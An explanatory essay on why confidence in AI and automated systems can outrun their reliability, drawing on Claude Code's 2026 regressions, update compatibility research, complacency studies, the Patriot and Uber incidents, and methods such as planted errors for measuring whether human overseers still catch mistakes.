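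Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests on changes, has engineers try them, and releases them to a small group first. It gives several reasons why these checks failed to catch three faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed. The evaluations were noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look contradictory.

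An average can conceal a routing fault. If a request sent to the wrong server is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, overall reliability falls by only 0.16 points when 0.8% of requests are misdirected, and by 3.2 points when 16% are. But for a user whose whole conversation is on the wrong server, reliability falls by the full 20 points.

It is hard to judge how strong a warning the early complaints were, because Anthropic does not report how often similar complaints turn out to have no cause. The unease of OpenAI's testers before the GPT-4o update is similarly hard to judge as a warning.

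### Claude Code in spring 2026

In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) reported on 14 April that users were complaining about Claude's performance. Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the company's products. The models had not changed, and developers who used them directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

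On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, intelligence was only slightly lower. On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100. The company had found no harm in weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic reversed or fixed the three changes on 7, 10 and 20 April.

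At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The deletion bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses Anthropic of silently degrading Claude Code for seven weeks while users assumed that the problem was their own. This is too harsh about the first change, a lower default reasoning setting, which Anthropic explained in a message inside the program. Anthropic later added notices at startup and made the control more visible, but most users kept the lower setting. They could have chosen more reasoning, yet many found the product less intelligent, so users can know about a change without knowing how it will affect their own work.

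### Updates that raise the average

An update that makes a system more accurate can still harm the people who use it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective, with an AI recommending answers. Players gained 4 cents when they accepted a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents when they accepted a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing.

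Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice would break even. To make money, players had to learn which objects it got wrong, for example all the blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players earned more if the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only the small blue squares. If Marvin now failed on a different kind of object, they earned less than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn again which objects it got wrong.

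Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means that an update introduces no new errors. When researchers retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the update's compatibility score was only 0.40. Developers can raise compatibility by adding a training penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. A moderate penalty lowered performance only slightly, while very high compatibility could lower it more.

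An update with a high compatibility score can still be unsafe if its new errors fall where users have learned to trust the system. In another example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor has learned to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients, and a 98% accurate replacement makes its errors on those patients. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, and the old system's 50 errors were all on younger patients, whose predictions the doctor always rechecked. The new system makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients. It is right on 930 of the 950 patients the old system got right, which gives a compatibility score of 98%. But if the doctor still rechecks only the predictions for younger patients, the number of uncorrected errors rises from 0 to 20.

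After an update, language models also get some questions wrong that they used to get right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models. Five updates within the same model family raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one programming benchmark, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, and the new ones failed on 10 to 17 of these. In one arithmetic problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The old version correctly calculated $7,425 a week, while the new one answered $2,925 because it counted one weekday instead of five.

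These models are far less capable than current ones, and the problem may be shrinking. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of language models that judge search results, found that such losses became rarer as a model matured. They were more common when the prompt made the model follow a rigid series of steps.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses "update opacity" for cases in which even an expert cannot tell why a new version of a system gives a different answer to the same input. The paper's invented example is a system that helps doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After new scanner software changes the images, the developer retrains the system, and its overall accuracy improves slightly. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and more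 of its borderline recommendations change.

If a doctor makes a bad decision without knowing about the change, the developer can still show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff. Hatherley acknowledges that human experts and medical guidelines also change their advice, but replies that an expert can explain why. That reply works less well for guidelines, which doctors may also follow without knowing the reasons for a revision.

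### A change in the cases

An operator's experience with a system can become out of date even if the system does not change. Hatherley gives the example of a celebrity who is diagnosed with a rare condition, which leads many more people to ask their doctors about it. A diagnostic system developed before the publicity is now used on a different group of patients.

Suppose the system flags 90% of patients who have the condition and 5% of those who do not. It assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition. It flags 90 of them, along with 45 healthy patients, so two-thirds of its flags are correct. Then 4,000 worried but healthy people come to be assessed. The system now flags 245 healthy patients along with the same 90 who have the condition, so only 27% of its flags are correct.

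But its overall reliability rises from 94.5% to 94.9%, because it handles most of the new patients correctly. A developer who watches only that figure would see no problem, even though a doctor who has learned that a flag usually means illness would now be wrong about most flagged patients.

### Complacency

A system's success can lead people to watch it less closely than they should, which researchers call complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people doing several tasks missed more automation failures when the automation's reliability had been constant than when it had varied. The effect disappeared when monitoring was their only task, so competing demands on attention seem to matter. Operators may stop looking at other information, explain it away, or look at it without taking it in.

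Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator cannot watch everything, and someone who samples a reliable system at a sensible rate will still miss some failures. A researcher has to establish how often a good operator would have checked before calling an operator complacent.

Suppose a check takes one minute and an undetected error wastes 30 minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. An operator who rightly believes that the system is 98% reliable should therefore leave its outputs unchecked. If reliability later falls to 90%, each unchecked output wastes three minutes on average, so checking would be worthwhile again, but the operator has stopped collecting the evidence that would reveal the drop.

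*Leaving money on the table* showed that people underused good diagnostic aids, so reliable aids do not always lead to over-reliance. Complacency and underuse may both be real, because someone weighing one piece of advice has their own judgment to defend, while someone monitoring a machine for hours mainly has to keep paying attention.

### Normalisation of deviance

Groups can also become used to warning signs. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's boosters, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. When engineers found damage after early flights, they analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Later flights ended safely despite more damage, and the engineers gradually accepted more of it. Vaughan argued that they followed NASA's normal procedures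 and did not knowingly gamble with lives.

The safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th, and 24 flights without a disaster support only a failure rate below about 12%. All 24 had also launched in warmer weather than Challenger did that day. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found seal damage on all four of the coldest of these flights, but on only three of the other 20.

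Like other accident studies, Vaughan's account benefits from hindsight. Engineers often study an unexpected fault and correctly conclude that it is harmless. Before an accident, this can look the same as normalisation. Also, not everyone at NASA and its contractors had come to accept the risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer argued against it, and their managers overruled them. Pressure to launch may therefore explain the final decision better than a shared change in belief.

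A team that runs a learned system could lower its standards in the same way. If the team once considered a 12% error rate alarming, several months without a serious accident may make that rate seem normal, even though the system has not improved.

### Monitoring the system and its inputs

Developers can look for a decline by regularly giving a system questions with known answers while it is in service. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and had developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software. How many questions a developer needs depends on the size of the decline:

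| Reliability falls from 90% to | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 100 |
| 85% | about 360 |
| 89% | about 8,000 |
| 89.84% | about 300,000 |

These numbers give a 90% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm in a single test. A team that tests every day would get a false alarm about every 20 days, so it would need a stricter threshold and more questions. The last row matches the earlier example of a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. If the developers tested each group of servers separately, they could detect the 20-point fall in the faulty group with about 30 questions to that group.

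Known-answer questions cannot reveal a change in the mix of scenarios, because the developer chooses them in advance. To detect such a change, engineers compare recent inputs with the training data and investigate when the difference exceeds a threshold. *Update Opacity* notes that fixed thresholds often work badly where conditions keep changing. Engineers can compare inputs without knowing the right answers, but the comparison does not show whether accuracy has fallen, and it misses cases where the same input now means something different.

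Monitoring outputs can also help. In the celebrity example, the share of patients the system flags falls from 13.5% to 6.7%. Developers who see such a change know that something has happened, and they can check a random sample of recent cases to find out how it has affected reliability.

### Informing operators and retesting updates

A change notice can warn operators that their experience may be out of date. Notifying them of every change would overwhelm them, so *Update Opacity* proposes a threshold. Developers measure several properties of the system when they deploy it and again after each update, and issue a notice if the total difference exceeds the threshold. They always compare against the original deployment, so a series of small updates can together trigger a notice. In the stroke example, a banner on the doctor's screen would explain that transfer recommendations for patients over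 75 may differ from before.

Hatherley doubts that such notices will help much if a system changes every other day, or if they give only general statistics to a doctor who has to decide about one patient. A notice also covers only the changes whose effects the developer knows about. Anthropic could not have announced the faults of August 2025 before finding them. But in early March 2026 the company was already investigating complaints, and it could have told users so. LeadDev demands similar information during an incident.

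Operators may also assume that any update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct an agent's moves in a simple grid game and then judge whether its next version was better. Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped, although the researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. They judged updates more accurately after watching both versions side by side in a situation where the versions' scores differed most. A developer can choose such a situation only after measuring where the two versions differ.

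Tan and colleagues recommend showing operators a summary of the system's past performance, but they did not test this. A record of the last 100 verdicts would save people from having to remember errors, but it would contain no more evidence than the ideal counter had. A record of the last 360 would show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% much more reliably, but only once most of those verdicts came after the fall. Both records require someone to find out which verdicts were right.

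Retesting after an update can reveal new errors before operators encounter them, if developers compare the versions case by case. If an update corrects 100 answers in a test and makes 40 correct ones wrong, the average shows only a gain of 60. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict which answers an update had made wrong, so that a system could send those requests back to the old version. No signal worked best for every task and update. Sending back the riskiest 10% of requests produced a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they describe, because the old version also gets some of those requests wrong.

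Retesting covers only the cases included in the test, and it happens only after the changes that prompt it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and it wants more of its employees to use the exact version customers have. These measures should catch more faults like those of 2026. Continuous monitoring is still needed to catch faults that appear between updates.

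The measures above concern the system, but complacency and normalisation of deviance occur in the people who work with it. A factory could test its inspectors by occasionally showing them wrong verdicts on castings whose condition it already knows and counting how many they catch. Before release, when no run of successes has yet reassured it, a team can also decide what error rate will trigger an investigation. Someone outside the project should have to approve any exception to that limit, because written limits can be waived repeatedly. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for one flight after another.

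## How developers' and operators' confidence affect each other

Developers and operators also draw conclusions from each other. When a company releases a system or a regulator certifies it, operators take this as evidence that it works. Developers count on operators to catch the remaining errors, and some, like one practitioner Vereschak and colleagues interviewed, treat a lack of complaints as good news. Both inferences have some basis, but developers may mean only that the system is safe while an attentive person watches it. An operator who concludes that it is safe without supervision will probably watch it less.

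### Fewer reports, more harm

Suppose a pension office uses a learned system to read scanned forms, and the system misreads 5% of them. Clerks check the outputs and report every error they catch to the developer. Errors they miss become wrong payments. At first the clerks catch 90% of the errors, so 1,000 forms produce 45 reports and 5 wrong payments. A year later the clerks have grown confident in the system and catch only 30%, so 1,000 forms produce 15 reports and 35 wrong payments. The system appears three times better to the developer because there are a third as many reports, even though wrong payments have increased sevenfold.

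With e for the error rate and c for the share of errors that operators catch,

reports = ec
harm = e(1 − c)

The developer sees only the product ec, where e is the system's error rate and c is the share of errors the clerks catch. This product falls by two-thirds if the system makes a third as many errors or if the clerks catch a third as large a share of them.

| Situation | Errors in 1,000 forms | Reports | Wrong payments |
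|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, clerks catch 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Same system, clerks catch 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Better system, clerks catch 90% | about 17 | 15 | about 2 |
| Better system, clerks catch 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |

A developer who sees 15 reports and assumes the clerks are as careful as ever will expect about 2 wrong payments, when there may be 35. In the last row, the system makes 60% fewer errors than at the start, yet wrong payments have almost tripled. If the clerks catch only 30% of errors, the error rate has to fall below about 0.7% before pensioners receive fewer wrong payments than at the start.

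The 90% and 30% figures are invented. Research on complacency supports the direction of the change, but its size will vary between workplaces.

The effect is weaker when the developer also learns of missed errors. If pensioners report half of the wrong payments, the developer receives about 48 reports per 1,000 forms at the start and about 33 later, a much smaller fall than if they reported none. If they report all of them, the developer receives 50 throughout and is not misled. The loop is therefore most dangerous where people do not notice the harm, or notice it only years later.

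### Counting one test several times

Confidence can also grow without any change in the reports. Suppose developers are 50% sure that a system is reliable, and it passes a test that a reliable system is four times as likely to pass as an unreliable one. Their odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so they are now 80% sure. The operators have no evidence of their own, but they see the developers' confidence and adopt the same 80%.

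If the developers treat the operators' confidence as a second test of the same strength, their odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the operators then do the same with the developers' confidence, their odds rise to 64 to 1, or 98%. Only one test has taken place, so everyone's confidence should still be 80%. The organisations that reviewed the Boeing 787's battery made a similar mistake when they all relied on one nail test.

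Operators gain evidence about a system's reliability when they check its outputs. Developers can use this evidence without counting their own confidence twice if they ask operators how many outputs they checked and how many were wrong, rather than how much they trust the system.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically. It is not a learned system, since engineers wrote its rules for classifying targets, but its crews, like operators of learned systems, had to decide how far to trust classifications they could not fully check. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The system had classified one, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic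 missile.

Patriot's reliability depends on what one counts. American units fired on 11 targets, two of them friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were wrong. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, points out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the war. On that count, Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000, although many flights never came near a battery. A crew could watch the system for a long time without seeing it shoot down a friendly aircraft.

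The Army had trained its crews to trust the system. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists this training among the contributory factors and adds that it had not focused on identifying false alarms. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who helped to investigate the shootdowns, traces the trust to the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, argues that Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles made the Army complacent. (Scientists have disputed how many missiles it actually stopped.)

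Meanwhile, the developers were relying on the crews. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army and its contractors assumed that operators would compensate for this, but never tested whether they could. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, so safety still depended on crews doubting the system. Their training did not cover the problem and taught them not to doubt the system. When operators performed badly in tests, officials often called it a training issue to fix later, and usually never fixed it.

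These findings support two parts of the loop. Operators drew confidence from the system's record and the Army's endorsement of it, and developers relied on operators without checking them. But a fall in reports did not mislead the developers, who had test results showing the problem. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a lasting repair.

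No one measured how many misclassifications crews caught before and after they came to trust the system. Crews may have become worse at catching them for a reason other than trust. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army acknowledged that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. An operator who has lost the skill to recognise errors can miss them even while remaining suspicious of the system.

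The Tornado crew's identification equipment had also failed without their knowledge, and the Patriot battery lacked its usual communications. The Ministry of Defence says the battery had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says it had less than ten seconds. Even a sceptical Patriot crew could have checked very little in ten seconds. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures.

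Excessive trust explains the loss of the F/A-18 less well. After the first shootdown, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired. The commanders had become more cautious, but their safeguard failed because the officer did not know or did not remember what the order would do.

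Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, so he had a reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system. The British and American investigators shared information, so their findings are not entirely independent.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a detailed account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

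The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second at that point, partly so that the human operator could take over. Uber had also programmed it not to apply emergency braking if this could no longer prevent the crash. The company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because the two systems could interfere with each other.

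The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the collision.

Uber's design relied on the operators, but the company did little to check on them. Each car carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when Uber removed one because a new tablet made it easier to record events and the company wanted to run more cars. Cameras filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber also encouraged operators to report one another, but an operator who worked alone had no colleague in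 the car to notice a violation.

The NTSB attributed the operator's inattention to complacency and found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. These numbers are weak evidence about fatal crashes, though they may feel reassuring. Even if all 73 runs had gone perfectly, a failure rate of up to 4% per run would still be plausible under the rule of three. The fleet's 50,000 runs come to about 560,000 miles, while human drivers in the United States average one death per roughly 92 million miles.

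The company's accident record could also have been misleading. It listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The test cars had people ready to intervene, two in each for much of the period, so the record could not establish how safe the system would be with one operator who was looking away.

Nobody knows how reliable the operator thought the car was. She may have trusted it, or she may have been bored and known that she was taking a risk. The NTSB reasonably inferred complacency from her behaviour, but that is not a measurement of her beliefs. It also did not find that a fall in error reports had made Uber more confident. The Tempe crash is therefore strong evidence that a developer can depend on supervision that is not happening, but much weaker evidence about how each side's confidence had grown.

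When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and kept the factory-fitted emergency braking on. It also installed cameras that, if an operator looked away for several seconds, sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. This gave the company direct evidence of whether its operators were paying attention, which it had previously inferred from an absence of complaints.

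### When approval becomes routine

*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a feature the Army added to Patriot after the shootdowns. When it is on, the system cannot fire until an operator consents. This protects friendly aircraft only if operators refuse consent when they should.

The same problem arises with AI agents for military headquarters. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents will scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing and oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence current tests can justify in such systems. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a system continually reassigns tasks as the condition of military units changes, and officers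 approve its recommendations. The number of recommendations determines the officers' workload, so they have the least time to review each one when operations are most intense.

Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when such a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. If officers approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. The scenario contains no measured data, but simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose officers approve every correct recommendation and reject some of the wrong ones:

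| Situation | Correct recommendations | Errors that officers catch | Approved | Wrong and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 80% | 92% | 2% |
| The system improves | 97.5% | 80% | 98% | 0.5% |
| Approval becomes routine | 90% | 20% | 98% | 8% |

Operators approve 98% of recommendations in both of the later situations, but they approve 16 times as many wrong ones when approval has become routine.

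Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why. The number of rejections can't show whether officers check recommendations carefully, because they reject 2% whether they do or not. The reasons help because officers who barely look will probably reject only glaring mistakes, such as an order to a unit that no longer exists. Reviewers can also use the reasons to remove cases in which the officer was wrong and the system was right.

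To separate the two, a tester can plant errors. The tester inserts recommendations that are known to be wrong among the real ones and counts how many the officers reject. Out of 50 planted errors, attentive officers would catch about 40 and inattentive ones about 10. Dividing the real rejection rate by the catch rate then gives an estimate of the system's own error rate:

2% / 0.8 = 2.5%
2% / 0.2 = 10%

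The log and the planted errors are both necessary, because the planted errors measure only the officers' attention and the log measures only the combined effect of that attention and the system's errors. Fifty planted errors give a rough estimate of the error rate. Because of chance variation, the estimate would usually fall between about 2% and 3% if the officers are attentive, and could fall between about 6% and 22% if they are not. These ranges don't overlap, so fifty planted errors are still enough to distinguish the two situations.

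Airports already use this method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. The planted errors have to be about as hard to notice as real ones, or the catch rate will be misleading. If planted errors are too frequent, officers may watch more closely than usual, which improves safety but means the measured rate holds only while the planting continues. In a military headquarters, the software must also cancel a planted recommendation as soon as someone approves it.

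Testers also have to repeat the measurement. Richard and colleagues note that an agent which keeps a memory of earlier work can change its behaviour without any update, so last month's error rate may no longer apply even if the officers are as careful as before.

### Measuring people and system together

Another approach is to measure outcomes when people use the system, without separately estimating the system's error rate and how often operators catch its errors. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening did this by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. In the AI group, software rated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest risk scores, and one read the rest.

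Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, report that radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The totals include cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, so the researchers could count cancers that both the software and the radiologist had missed, and they eventually learned of most of the harmful errors. If the radiologists had relied too much on the software, the missed cancers would have tended to lower the detection rate with AI.

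Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Between screenings, 82 cancers appeared in the AI group and 93 in the other, but this 12% reduction was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these additional cancers might have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm.

The trial is good evidence that this software and these radiologists worked well together in Sweden's screening programme. But it tested one AI product with one type of mammography machine, and a clinic with different equipment or patients may get different results. The comparison with two readers does not directly apply in countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The trial also cannot rule out that radiologists will become less careful after many years with the software, or that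 a later version will make different mistakes.

A single clinic would struggle to check this itself. At the rates in the trial, a clinic that screens 10,000 women would have about 80 cancers to count. Chance alone could move the share of cancers it detects by about nine percentage points in either direction, more than the difference between the trial's two groups. The clinic would also have to wait until the next round of screening to count the cancers it had missed. Clinics could pool their results, and in the meantime each could use planted cases to check whether its radiologists still notice what the software misses.

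### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on that output automatically.

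EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to Patriot.

Awareness would probably have helped the Patriot crews, whose training had not prepared them for the system's known mistakes. It is less likely to have been enough in Tempe, where Uber had taught its operators about the car's limitations and told them to keep their hands close to the wheel, and the operator had passed the course. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that operators must catch, or require anyone to measure how many they do catch. A provider could warn operators about automation bias in the manual and still not know whether they were checking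 the outputs.
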